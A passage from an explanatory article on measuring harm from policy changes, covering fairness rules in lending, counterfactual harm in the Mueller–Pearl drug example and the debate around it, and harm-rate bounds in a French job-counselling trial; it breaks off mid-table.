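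The most direct test is to lend to a random sample of people below the cut-off. But if 70 of 100 trial borrowers repay, the 95% confidence interval for the repayment rate runs from about 61% to 79%. Loans lower scores on average when the rate is below two thirds, so the lender cannot rule out that harm. The lender would need about 1,200 trial loans to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 70% from two thirds, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. About 360 of these borrowers would fail to repay and lose 150 points each.

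Valdrighi and colleagues warn that learning from random decisions can be unethical in some fields, such as when a judge decides on bail by tossing a coin. Trial loans are easier to defend because an applicant can turn one down, but the applicant would have to know about the risk.

### When a fairer rule costs the lender nothing

Valdrighi and colleagues also ask what happens when the same people apply again with their new scores. On past data, a fairer rule usually costs the lender money, but they show that this cost can disappear after one round of lending.

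One simulation used 500,000 applicants based on the 2003 credit scores and a lender that loses five times as much on a failed loan as it earns on a repaid one. Its main measure of fairness is the highest refusal rate among the groups. Under this measure, giving more weight to fairness never lowers any group's approval rate.

The profit-maximising cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. When repayment raised a score by 75 points, every cut-off above about 580 was a poor choice, because some lower cut-off was at least as good for the lender in the second round and no worse for fairness. The same was true of cut-offs above about 620 when repayment raised scores by 37.5 points, and of cut-offs above about 550 when it raised them by 150. The cut-off for White applicants did not change.

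The lender can gain from slightly lowering the cut-off because a borrower just below the old cut-off who repays moves above it and becomes a profitable customer. A borrower who fails to repay drops further below it, and the lender can refuse that person next time at no cost. The formula for the effect of this change therefore does not include the number of points a borrower loses by failing to repay. The change can be good for the lender and fairer to the group even if the scores of those who fail to repay fall a great deal.

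The result depends on the measures of fairness and success. When Valdrighi and colleagues required similar refusal rates instead, the lender also raised the cut-off for White applicants, from about 600 to as much as 700, and did best in the second round by ignoring fairness. In another simulation, where scores could only fall, the researchers judged the lender by the accuracy of its decisions instead of its profit. Giving some weight to fairness then improved accuracy, because Black borrowers who failed to repay became easier to identify as bad risks.

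### A fairness rule that takes loans away

A fairness rule can hurt a group even if loans are good for everyone who gets them. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, show how this happens when a regulator misjudges what borrowers value. Their example, scaled up, has two groups of 210 people, each split into three classes of 70.

| | Chance of repaying in each class | People approved | Share of reliable borrowers approved |
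|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 75%, 75%, 25% | 140 | 86% |
| Second group | 100%, 0%, 0% | 70 | 100% |

The lender loses twice as much on a failed loan as it earns on a repaid one, so it approves people whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. If everyone values a loan equally, the second group is worse off, since it gets half as many loans. But a regulator who cares about equal opportunity requires the lender to equalise the last column. Approving more people in the first group would be expensive, so the lender refuses 10 of the 70 reliable borrowers in the second. This is levelling down, because the first group still gets 140 loans while the second, which already had fewer, drops to 60.

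Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the fairness rule cannot lower the worse-off group's average welfare if the regulator's measure and the borrowers' real preferences agree on which group is worse off under the profit-maximising rule. Everyone in that group who would have received a loan under the profit-maximising rule also still receives one.

A regulator with only rough information can sometimes check the condition. Suppose the regulator's estimate of a loan's value is within a factor of 1.5 of the true value for every borrower. Then the two measures are sure to agree if the regulator estimates one group's welfare at more than 1.5² = 2.25 times the other's.

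The guarantee of average welfare assumes that a loan does no harm, on average, to people with the same recorded characteristics. Ben-Porat and colleagues say that their results also hold without this assumption, but the outcome curve is a counterexample. If a rule requiring equal approval rates makes the lender in the earlier table give 700 loans instead of 200, everyone who had a loan keeps it, but the group's average score falls. The rule can harm the group even when it was worse off to begin with by both measures.

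### Fair models that most people prefer

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Popularizing Fairness*, count how many people are worse off after a switch to a fairer model. They assume everyone wants approval, so a person is worse off if the new model gives them a lower chance of it. A model's popularity is the share of people whose chance is at least as high as before. Anyone with both models can calculate this share without knowing who would repay.

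One example applies two fair models to six people, four in the first group and two in the second. The models have the same accuracy and the same gap between groups.

| | Chances of approval, first group | Chances of approval, second group | People worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 75% each | 25% each | |
| Fair model one | 75% each | 55% each | 0 |
| Fair model two | 100%, 67%, 67%, 67% | 100%, 10% | 4 |

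Under both fair models, the first group's average stays at 75% and the second group's rises from 25% to 55%. Each model is a Pareto improvement for the groups, but the second model makes four of the six people worse off.

Estornell and colleagues tested three existing fairness methods on data about reoffending, income, crime and law school. When the models these methods produced made decisions partly by chance, they often left more than half of the population worse off. Models that didn't use chance usually left fewer people worse off, since many people get the same decision before and after the switch to such a model.

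They then developed two ways of adjusting a fair model to reach a chosen level of popularity. The first makes the smallest change to people's chances of approval that meets the popularity and fairness targets. For example, to make the second fair model acceptable to all six people, it would raise the three chances of 67% to 75% and the chance of 10% to 25%. The other method sorts people into bands by score and holds a lottery in each band, with separate odds for each group. In tests, the adjusted models reached a popularity of 95% with fixed decisions and 80% with random ones, with little loss in predictive performance.

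The adjustment in the six-person example works by approving more people, 4.5 on average instead of 4.1. A lender that already gives out all of a fixed number of loans can raise one person's chance only by lowering someone else's. Popularity is also measured across the whole population, so a model with 80% popularity could make every member of a small group worse off. Popularity also doesn't reflect how much each person loses.

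The assumption that approval is always better is a particular problem in lending, where a false positive is a loan to someone who will fail to repay. Estornell and colleagues found that higher popularity leads to more false positives, because the adjusted model has to keep many of the old model's mistakes in people's favour. A lender that approves everybody is 100% popular by this definition. But in the group of 1,000 people, approving just 700 lowers the average score, and 245 borrowers lose 150 points each.

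## A drug with the same average benefit for men and women

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, describe an invented drug that lowers the death rate from a disease by 28 percentage points in both women and men. The drug kills no women, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21% who would otherwise have survived. A randomised trial alone cannot reveal this difference, but Mueller and Pearl work it out by also looking at which patients choose to take the drug. Statisticians disagree about whether doctors should act on the result.

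### A trial and a survey

After the trial and the drug's approval, a survey follows patients who decide for themselves, and 70% of each sex take it.

| | Women who survived | Men who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, with the drug | 489 of 1,000 (49%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |
| Trial, without the drug | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |
| Survey, chose the drug | 378 of 1,400 (27%) | 980 of 1,400 (70%) |
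| Survey, avoided the drug | 420 of 600 (70%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |
| Survey, everyone | 798 of 2,000 (40%) | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) |

Suppose the default policy gives nobody the drug and the new policy gives it to everyone. Survival rises from 21% to 49% in each sex, so the new policy passes the no-harm constraint for both. These survival rates are consistent with any harm rate from zero to 21%, with the share saved between 28% and 49%.

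The trial shows that the drug helps both men and women on average, but the survey alone makes it look dangerous for women and useless for men. In the survey, women who take the drug die far more often than women who avoid it, and men do equally well either way. The results differ because the people who choose the drug are not like those who avoid it. Mueller and Pearl suggest, for example, that many of the women who chose it were already at an advanced stage of the disease. Researchers usually treat such differences as a source of error, but here they make it possible to calculate the harm rate.

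### What the patients' choices reveal

A simpler case from Mueller and Pearl shows why patients' choices are informative. Suppose 10% of patients in a trial die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. Suppose also that nobody dies outside the trial, where patients choose whether to take the drug. If the drug did nothing, 10% would die whatever they chose, so it must affect some patients, and they must somehow be choosing correctly.

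Different choices could rule out the other explanation. If everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived, the drug could not save anybody, because a patient it saves must survive with it and die without it, and neither group contains such a person.

The same reasoning works for the men in the main example. Because the trial assigned the drug at random, about 70 of every 100 men who get it would have chosen it anyway. According to the survey, 70% of such men survive on the drug, which is 49 men. Only 49 of the 100 survive in total, so none of the 30 men who would have avoided the drug survive on it.

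Of every 100 men who don't get the drug, 21 survive. The survey shows that 70% of the 30 avoiders, or 21 men, survive without it. They account for all the survivors, so none of the 70 choosers would survive without the drug.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, oppose using such results to choose treatments, but they prove a general formula for this step. For people who would avoid the drug, it is

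survival with the drug = (trial survival with the drug − share of all patients who chose it and survived) ÷ share of avoiders.

This is (49 − 49) ÷ 30, or 0%, for men and (48.9 − 18.9) ÷ 30, or 100%, for women. A corresponding formula gives choosers' survival without the drug.

| Group | Share of that sex | Survive without the drug | Survive with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who would choose it | 70% | 0% | 27% |
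| Women who would avoid it | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Men who would choose it | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Men who would avoid it | 30% | 70% | 0% |

In each row, one of the two survival rates is either 0% or 100%, so the rates determine how many people the drug saves and how many it kills. For instance, all the men who would avoid the drug would die if they took it, so it kills the 70% who would survive without it. The next table adds up the results for every 100 people of each sex.

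| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the drug | 28 | 49 |
| Killed by the drug | 0 | 21 |
| Survive either way | 21 | 0 |
| Die either way | 51 | 30 |

Most data would leave a range instead of a single number. Mueller and Pearl use limits that Tian and Pearl (2000) derived in *Probabilities of Causation*. Write p0 and p1 for survival without and with the drug in the trial, s for survival in the survey, and h for the harm rate. The lower limit is

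h ≥ max(0, p0 − p1, s − p1, p0 − s).

The third term matters for the men. When they choose for themselves, 70% survive, but if all of them had to take the drug, only 49% would survive. Requiring the drug would change the treatment only of men who would otherwise have avoided it, so at least 21% of all men would survive without it and die with it. Since h cannot exceed p0, which is also 21%, h is exactly 21%.

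For women, the lower limit is zero. The upper limit is the smallest of four terms, and the one that matters here is

p0 − p1 + (share who chose the drug and survived) + (share who avoided it and died).

This is 21 − 48.9 + 18.9 + 9, which is also zero.

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man faces a difficult decision. They also criticise a common measure of a drug's benefit, the number of patients a doctor must treat to save one. Doctors usually calculate it by dividing 1 by the average effect, which gives about 3.6 for both sexes. That is correct for women but not for men, because the drug saves about one man in two and kills about one in five.

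### How fragile the calculation is

The calculation assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same kinds of people. It also assumes that a patient who takes the drug has the same outcome whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that taking part in a trial can create fears and expectations that affect how patients respond.

Dawid and Senn consider it very implausible that the people in the trial and the survey would be alike. They cite TARGET, a study of arthritis drugs in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. Although the two parts had nearly identical protocols, their patients differed at the start, and even patients on lumiracoxib had different results in the two parts. A trial and a survey would normally differ more than the two parts of TARGET did.

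Even small errors can produce impossible survival rates. Mueller and Pearl gave the women 489 survivors on the drug instead of 490 so that the range would shrink to a single value. With 490, the formula would imply that 100.3% of the women who would avoid the drug survive on it. If 470 of the men had survived on the drug instead of 490, the formula would imply a survival rate of about −7% among the men who would avoid it. In a trial with 1,000 men on the drug, chance alone could easily cause a difference of 20 survivors.

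### Two definitions of harm

Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish counterfactual harm from interventionist harm. The drug does counterfactual harm to the 21% of men it kills. Interventionist harm occurs when a patient gets a treatment whose expected outcome is worse than the alternative's, given everything relevant the doctor knows about the patient. A recorded fact, such as the patient's sex, is relevant if the doctor knows whether the treatment helps or hurts patients who share it, on average.

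If Y(1) and Y(0) are the patient's outcomes with and without treatment, and L stands for the relevant facts, giving the treatment causes interventionist harm when

E[Y(1) | L] < E[Y(0) | L].

The group-level no-harm constraint requires that the new policy cause no interventionist harm to any patient, judged as if the doctor knew only the patient's group g.

If the doctor knows only that the patient is a man, the drug raises his chance of survival from 21% to 49%, so giving it to him causes no interventionist harm. If the doctor also knows that he would have avoided the drug, it lowers his chance from 70% to zero, so giving it to him causes interventionist harm. Whether the same man suffers interventionist harm therefore depends on what the doctor knows, while whether he suffers counterfactual harm does not.

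Sarvet and Stensrud argue that "first, do no harm" must cover more than counterfactual harm. Medical ethics also covers risks of harm, and the test for a doctor who imposes a risk is whether they met the standard of due care. If two treatments do equally well on average in a trial, a doctor may use either and still meet that standard, even though some patients would have done better on the other one.

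American malpractice law seems to rely on counterfactuals, because liability depends on whether the patient would have been fine "but for" the doctor's actions. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that if liability requires certainty that the patient would have been fine, a court needs to know only that the bad outcome was certain with the treatment and impossible without it. By that standard, a doctor would not be liable for the death of a man who would have avoided the drug, because 30% of such men die without it too.

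### Intended treatment as a group

In statistics, a patient's *intended treatment* is the treatment they would choose if free to do so. Patients have this intention before treatment begins, so a doctor can use it to define groups, just like age or sex.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove that adding choice data raises the lower limit on the harm rate exactly when the drug's average effect has opposite signs in people who would choose it and people who would avoid it. This is because a group's harm rate must be at least as large as any fall in its survival. The drug lowers survival by 70 percentage points among men who would avoid it, and they make up 30% of men, so the harm rate among all men is at least 21%.

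Comparing patients who would choose the drug with those who would avoid it can reveal harm hidden by the overall average only if the drug raises survival in one group and lowers it in the other. If survival rose in both groups, neither increase would prove that anyone was harmed. If it fell in both, the losses would add up to the overall fall, which the trial already shows. Among women, survival rises by 27 points in those who would choose the drug and by 30 in those who would avoid it. Data on their choices leave the lower limit on the share of women harmed at zero and reduce only the upper limit, from 21% to zero.

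The group-level constraint can therefore protect the men if the list of groups includes "men who would avoid the drug". The constraint then forbids giving the drug to that group, because their survival would fall from 70% to zero. Enforcing it requires knowing only the average outcomes for each group, not what would have happened to any particular man. The table shows how many of every 100 people survive under different policies.

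| Policy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the drug | 21 | 21 |
| Everybody gets the drug | 49 | 49 |
| Patients get what they would choose | 40 | 70 |

The best policy is to let the men choose, as they did in the survey, and to give the drug to all the women, including those who would avoid it. Mueller and Pearl suggest looking for a marker, such as a gene, that identifies the men whom the drug would kill, and calculate that withholding it from them would raise survival among men to 70%. Withholding the drug from every man who would avoid it also gives 70% survival, so intended treatment is already a good enough marker.

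Mueller and Pearl later insisted that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the survey. They prove that a trial and a survey together show a harm rate above zero exactly when they show a fall in average survival among choosers or among avoiders, so the two kinds of analysis detect harm in the same cases.

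They also draw on Dawid and Senn's result that the combined data determine the harm rate exactly only if at least one treatment has a guaranteed outcome among choosers, and at least one does among avoiders. Few real drugs are so predictable. For the example to hold, the men would also have to be remarkably good at avoiding whichever option was certain to kill them.

However, a drug that benefits every group on average can still harm individuals. Dawid and Senn keep the trial results but change the survey so that, of every 100 patients, 20 choose the drug and survive, 50 choose it and die, 10 avoid it and survive, and 20 avoid it and die. The drug then raises survival from about 16% to 29% among choosers and from 33% to 97% among avoiders. This satisfies the no-harm constraint for both groups, but up to 12% of all patients may still be people who would die with the drug and live without it.

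Using intended treatment also has practical limits. A clinic would have to ask patients what they would choose before recommending anything. Patients who say they would choose the drug would have to resemble the people who chose it in the survey, and they could stop resembling them once news of the results spreads. A trial can avoid some of these problems by asking participants which treatment they prefer before assigning one. It can then measure the drug's effect in each preference group without a survey.

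### Giving more weight to harm

If the doctor doesn't know what a man would choose, the only options are to give him the drug or withhold it. The drug raises his chance of survival, but some people think killing a patient is worse than failing to save one.

Richens and colleagues turn this view into a formula. An ordinary decision rule looks only at the average gain, which is benefit minus harm, so it will accept one more death caused by treatment in return for one more death prevented. Richens and colleagues subtract an extra penalty λ for each unit of harm. For survival, the score of a treatment is then

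b − (1 + λ)h = (p1 − p0) − λh,

where b is the share saved and h the share killed. In percentage points, the drug's score is 28 for women whatever the penalty, and 28 − 21λ for men. A rule with λ = 1 still recommends the drug to men, with a score of 7. A rule with λ = 2, which counts a death caused as three times as bad as a death prevented, gives a score of −14 and rejects it.

Avoiding harm in this sense is different from avoiding risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests $80 for a return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make an extra trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and give her back her $80. If the return is negative, which has a probability of 16%, multiplying the investment leaves her worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. Cancelling removes all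 risk, but it leaves her worse off if the return would have exceeded $80, which has a probability of 58%. The extra trade is the only option that can never harm her, because it adds $10 whatever the return.

Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that a doctor needs only the patient's chances of recovery with and without treatment, given what is known about the patient, and that choosing the option with the higher chance leads to the most recoveries. Under a rule that requires the benefit to be more than three times the harm, men go untreated, because the drug would benefit 49% of them and harm 21%. Only 21% of men then survive, compared with 49% if treated, and Dawid and Senn find this hard to call ethical.

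They also doubt that potential outcomes are real, because a man's outcome under a treatment he never gets would be a fact only if his body and circumstances determined it in advance. Sarvet and Stensrud add that nobody can check directly how well a policy based on counterfactual harm has worked. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a compromise that keeps counterfactuals without assuming that everything is determined in advance.

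The objection about survival is the stronger one. A man who knows only his sex and wants to live would take the drug. A doctor who withholds it to avoid causing his death gives more weight to the difference between killing and letting die than to the man's chance of survival. But the objection applies only when nobody can find out what he would choose. If the doctor can ask him, under both approaches the doctor should follow his choice.

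### Whether such preferences are consistent

Gelman and Mikhaeil use their Russian roulette example to show how extra weight on harm can lead to absurd advice. With independent outcomes, switching from the gun that kills with probability 1/6 to the one that kills with probability 1/7 saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills with probability 5/42. A rule that counts a death prevented half as much as a death caused gives the switch a score of

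0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

so it recommends keeping the deadlier gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil would compare the two chances of survival first and apply the weights afterwards. The switch then raises the chance of survival for every player, and its score is positive.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that giving extra weight to harm can be reasonable in another setting with the same numbers. Suppose a judge can release people before trial or require cash bail, and 5/6 of those released and 6/7 of those given bail would not be rearrested. If each person's outcomes under the two options are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to harm caused by the state and choose release, even though slightly more people would be rearrested. Koch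 and colleagues also object that Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution removes the extra weight on harm, because under mild conditions it always leads to the same decisions as some ordinary rule.

The drug is more like the bail case than the guns case. The men's choices predict whom it can save and whom it can kill, so its effect depends on something about each man and not only on chance.

Another objection is that counting harm can produce a circular ranking of treatments. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show this with three invented options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. They rank outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

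| Option | Worse outcome (rank) | Better outcome (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less extensive resistance (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

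If every outcome has a fixed score, ranking the options by their average scores cannot produce a cycle like this. But the ranking then depends on the scores chosen. Sawant and Stensrud give two sets of scores that rank the six outcomes in the same way. One set makes strong antibiotics the best option and no treatment the worst, and the other reverses the order of the options.

Koch and colleagues accept that such circles can occur when people compare treatments in pairs. But they prove that preferences about harm are consistent if they apply to complete descriptions of a case, including the decision and the outcomes under every option. Comparing each treatment with the same default also prevents a circle, because each treatment then has a single score. If the default is no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm, while weak antibiotics harm more than they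 help.

The proof shows that a doctor can be harm-averse without being irrational, but it does not answer Dawid and Senn's ethical objection, because a doctor with consistent preferences can still let more patients die.

### Which rules a trial can evaluate

A harm-averse rule also needs information that trials don't usually provide. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, ask which rules an ideal experiment can evaluate. They describe a rule by its loss, a number that measures how bad a decision is for a person. A standard loss depends only on the decision and its outcome, whereas a counterfactual loss can also depend on what would have happened under the other decisions. A policy's risk is its average loss.

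Koch and Imai prove that an experiment can identify the difference in risk between any two policies if and only if the loss is additive. For two options, this means that it has the form

loss = w0(d, Y(0)) + w1(d, Y(1)) + c(Y(0), Y(1)),

where d is the decision. The first two terms each depend on only one potential outcome, so the experiment can measure their averages separately. The last term can combine the outcomes in any way, but it does not depend on the decision and cancels out when an analyst compares two policies. To identify the risk itself, and not just a difference, it must be possible to write the loss without the last term.

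Suppose a death caused by the drug counts w times as much as a death prevented. The table shows how much giving the drug adds to the loss for each type of person, compared with withholding it.

| Type of person | Y(0) | Y(1) | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by the drug | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Killed by the drug | 1 | 0 | w |
| Survives either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dies either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the loss were additive, the added loss would be the sum of one number that depends on Y(0) and another that depends on Y(1). The first two rows together contain each value of Y(0) and Y(1) once, and so do the last two. Both pairs would therefore have the same total, which requires w − 1 = 0. So the loss is additive only if w = 1, meaning that a death caused counts as much as a death prevented.

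Giving the drug to 100 women changes their total loss by −28, and giving it to 100 men changes theirs by 21w − 49. These are equal only if w = 1. If w = 3, the drug lowers the loss by 28 for women and raises it by 14 for men. The trial results are the same for both sexes, so unless w = 1, any formula that uses only those results must give the wrong answer for at least one sex.

Koch and Imai show that with only two options, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some standard loss. With three or more, an additive loss can include penalties that no standard loss can. Suppose a judge can release a person, supervise them or detain them until trial. An additive loss can penalize detaining someone who would not have committed a crime if released, because that penalty depends only on the outcome under release. It cannot include a separate penalty for releasing someone who commits a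 crime but would not have done so under supervision, because that penalty depends on the outcomes under both release and supervision.

A doctor who wants to give extra weight to harm therefore needs more than the trial data. The doctor could assume that the drug never harms anyone, which makes the extra weight irrelevant, or use a causal model, as Richens and colleagues do to choose drug doses. They report finding doses that are much less harmful and equally effective, but the harm they calculate depends on the model as well as on the trial data.

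The doctor can also work with the range of possible harm rates, but must then decide how to handle the uncertainty. With w = 3 and only the trial results, the drug's score for either sex could be anywhere between −14 and 28, while withholding the drug always scores zero. A doctor who wants the best worst case would withhold it. A doctor who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would give it, because wrongly giving it loses at most 14 points, while wrongly withholding it could lose 28. A doctor who considers every harm rate from zero to 21% equally likely would also give it, because its average score is 7.

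## Job counselling in France and how many people lose by a change

In 2007, France tested intensive counselling for people at risk of long-term unemployment. Public employment offices ran one programme and private companies ran another. Both raised the share of people who found work, but someone who would have found a job in one programme might have stayed unemployed in the other. Kallus used the trial to estimate how many people a switch between programmes could harm in this way. His method relies on what employment offices already record about job seekers, such as age, education and work experience.

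### A trial of three kinds of counselling

Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand (2014), in *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers*, report results for 43,977 people at 216 local offices. When people registered as unemployed, a computer program randomly assigned them to the standard service or offered them one of the two intensive programmes. Anyone who turned down an intensive programme got the standard service.

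| | Standard | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 4,565 | 3,385 | 36,027 |
| Job seekers per counsellor | About 120 | Up to 40 | Up to 40 |
| Meetings | Monthly | Weekly | Weekly |
| Cost per participant | €120 | €657 | €900 to €3,947 |
| Share who joined | | 32% | 40% |
| Left the unemployment register for a job within six months | 23.0% | 26.2% | 24.8% |

The last row includes people who declined the offer. Both programmes did significantly better than the standard service, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

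The two programmes may also have suited different people. The private companies received 30% of their maximum fee when someone enrolled, and the rest only if they found a lasting job. Behaghel and colleagues found that the private programme was significantly less effective for the most employable job seekers. They suggest that counsellors may have given these job seekers less support, expecting them to find work anyway.

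Suppose the private programme is the default and a government considers replacing it with the public one. The switch raises the average, so it passes a no-harm constraint for job seekers as a whole. The harm rate is the share of people who would have found work within six months under the private programme but not under the public one.

### The range for each type of person

Call everyone with the same recorded data a type. For each type x, write p0(x) for the share who find work under the default and p1(x) for the share who find work after the switch. A trial can estimate both. Kallus proves that the harm rate h can take any value in this range, and no other:

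average of max(0, p0(x) − p1(x)) ≤ h ≤ average of min(p0(x), 1 − p1(x)).

Both averages cover all types, weighted by size. At the lower end, a type that loses on average contributes its average loss, and every other type contributes zero. If the lower end is above zero, the switch must harm someone.

The distance between the two ends is the average of

min(p0(x), 1 − p0(x), p1(x), 1 − p1(x)).

This is zero only if every type of job seeker has a success rate of 0% or 100% under at least one of the two options. Kallus gives the same condition for knowing the harm rate exactly. Age, education and work history rarely predict the outcome of a job search that well.

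### What a finer division can prove

In the earlier example, the group's success rate rises from 50% to 55%, and the harm rate can be anything from 0 to 45%. Suppose half the group has recent work experience and half does not.

| | Success under the default | Success after the switch | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without recent experience | 10% | 30% | 0 to 10% |
| With recent experience | 90% | 80% | 10% to 20% |
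| Whole group | 50% | 55% | 5% to 15% |

The group still passes the no-harm constraint, but at least 5% of its members must lose by the switch, because the experienced half's success rate falls by 10 points. The maximum share who could lose also falls, because only 10% of the inexperienced half had a job to lose and only 20% of the experienced half are out of work after the switch.

Some divisions do not narrow the range. If both halves had gone from 50% to 55%, it would still be 0 to 45%. But *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* proves that a finer division never widens it.

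The paper also proves that four categories are enough to get the narrowest range the data allow, however many types there are. For the lower end, an analyst needs to separate only the types that lose on average from those that do not. For the upper end, the analyst separates types by whether their two success rates add up to more than 100%. Combining the two divisions gives at most four categories, though it is hard to work out which type belongs in which.

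In a simulation from the same paper, a treatment doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%. Those two rates alone are consistent with a harm rate anywhere from zero to about 20%. When the analyst sorts people correctly by their recorded traits, the estimated range narrows to between 19.2% and 19.8%, which means that nearly everyone who would have succeeded without the treatment fails with it.

Real data are usually less informative. The paper also analyses a trial of HIV drugs, in which the share of patients whose immune cell count had increased after about 20 weeks was 11.9 percentage points higher with combination therapy. Without data on patients' traits, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 43.6%. With those data, one method narrowed the range to between 0.4% and 31.8%. After allowing for sampling error, even at a confidence level of only 75%, the lower end was zero again, so the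 trial did not prove that the therapy harmed anyone.

### What the job-search data prove

Kallus calculated a range for the share of people who would lose out from a switch between each pair of programmes. Three switches raise average employment: from the standard service to either intensive programme, and from the private programme to the public one. For all three, the lower end of the range was zero without personal data but above zero with it, even after allowing for sampling error. Each of these switches would therefore leave some people out of work who would otherwise have had a job.

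The proven harm is small compared with the harm that remains possible. In the paper's figure, the lower ends are at most about 6%, while the upper ends are roughly 22% to 26%. Personal data barely reduced the upper ends because success rates were low. If a type's two success rates add up to less than 100%, its upper limit is its success rate under the default. If this is true of every type, the upper end for the whole population is the default's overall success rate, however finely the analyst divides people.

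Replacing either programme with the other for everyone harms some people. Kallus estimates that moving from the private programme to the public one raises average employment by 1.22 percentage points. If the types that lose from this switch account for a total loss of 3 points, the other types must gain 4.22 points, and the opposite switch would take those gains away.

In a separate analysis of this switch, Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, ranked types of job seeker by how much they stood to gain and looked at those at the bottom. He found, at 90% confidence, that the switch lowers average employment in a group containing about 56% of job seekers. The share of people who lose a job through the switch must be smaller, at most 25%, because only about 25% would have found work under the private programme.

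That result depended on detailed records. The full data included education, sex, family status, nationality, region, previous occupation, reason for unemployment and target wage. When Kallus used only age, nationality (African or not), whether people had dropped out of high school and whether they lived in the Paris region, he found no significant risk. An office that recorded only those four facts would have had no evidence of harm, even though the same people would have been worse off.

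### How an analyst can find harm that is not there

Detailed records also make false alarms more likely, because with many small types, some will appear to lose by chance. The formula for the lower end adds up the losses and ignores the gains, so these random errors do not cancel out. An analyst who inserts estimated success rates directly into the formula could conclude that a harmless change hurts people.

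*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* shows this in simulated trials with 500 people and a true harm rate of 0.1%. One common prediction method, used in this way, gave an average range of 2.5% to 11.7%. In 1,000 trials, its range never contained the true rate.

The remedy is to use one part of the data to predict which types lose and another part to measure how much they lose. The trial makes the first step fairly simple. Suppose half of the participants get each programme. The analyst scores people who find work +2 if they were in the public programme and −2 if they were in the private one, and scores everyone else zero. The average score for any type then estimates how much higher that type's success rate is under the public programme than under the private one. A regression can predict these scores from people's recorded traits.

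The regression may put some types in the wrong category. But the true lower end is the largest total loss for any selection of types, so a wrong selection can only have a smaller loss. If the analyst measures the loss on fresh data, mistakes in the regression make the proven harm too low on average. Kallus proves that his estimates have this property in large samples, so a lower end above zero is fairly strong evidence of harm.

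### People who declined the offer

These ranges do not take into account that people in the French trial who turned down an intensive programme got the standard service, just as they would have without the offer. If the offer itself made no difference to these people, replacing the standard service with an offer of the public programme could harm only the 32% who joined.

Behaghel and colleagues estimate that around 20% of people would have found work without the programme. If that is true of those who joined, the offer can have kept at most roughly 6% of job seekers (20% of the 32% who joined) from finding a job, far below the 23% that the overall success rates allow. The same calculation for the private programme gives about 8%. As with the drug for men and women, we can learn more from people's choices than from a long list of personal data.

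### Luck and other job seekers

Finding a job depends heavily on luck, so it may be wrong to assume that each person's outcome under each programme is fixed in advance. If so, Gelman and Mikhaeil's objection about the two guns applies to much of the range, but not to its lower end. If a type's success rate falls from 90% to 80%, its members are worse off on average whether their individual outcomes are fixed or random. The lower end includes only losses of this kind, which Sarvet and Stensrud call interventionist harm.

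The results also depend on how success is defined. Someone who finds a job in the seventh month counts as a failure, and so does someone who takes a job but stays on the unemployment register. When Behaghel and colleagues also counted people who worked at least 110 hours a month while registered, the success rate under the standard service rose from 23.0% to 35.8%. The two intensive programmes then differed by only 0.4 percentage points.

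None of these figures includes harm to other job seekers. If counselling helps one person get a job that another would have got, the second person loses without changing programmes. Behaghel and colleagues acknowledge that such displacement can make a programme's benefits look larger than they are. Kallus's ranges exclude this harm because he assumes that one person's programme does not affect another's outcome.

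### Choosing the better option for each type

A government could avoid the proven harm by keeping the default for every type of person who would lose on average. Kallus points out that no group defined by the recorded data would then be worse off on average. He adds that using all the data to assign counselling is usually impractical. The effects may change over time, and people may object on ethical grounds to, for example, choosing someone's counselling by their nationality.

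If a rule never lowers any type's success rate, every type contributes zero to the lower bound on how many people lose. Nobody can therefore prove from the same data that the rule harms anyone, even if it harms many people.

In the earlier example, the rule would switch only the people without recent experience. Overall success would be 60%, compared with 50% under the default and 55% if everyone switched. The harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5%. Now suppose the office also records whether people have a driving licence, which splits the inexperienced half into two quarters.

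| | Share of the group | Success under the default | Success after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
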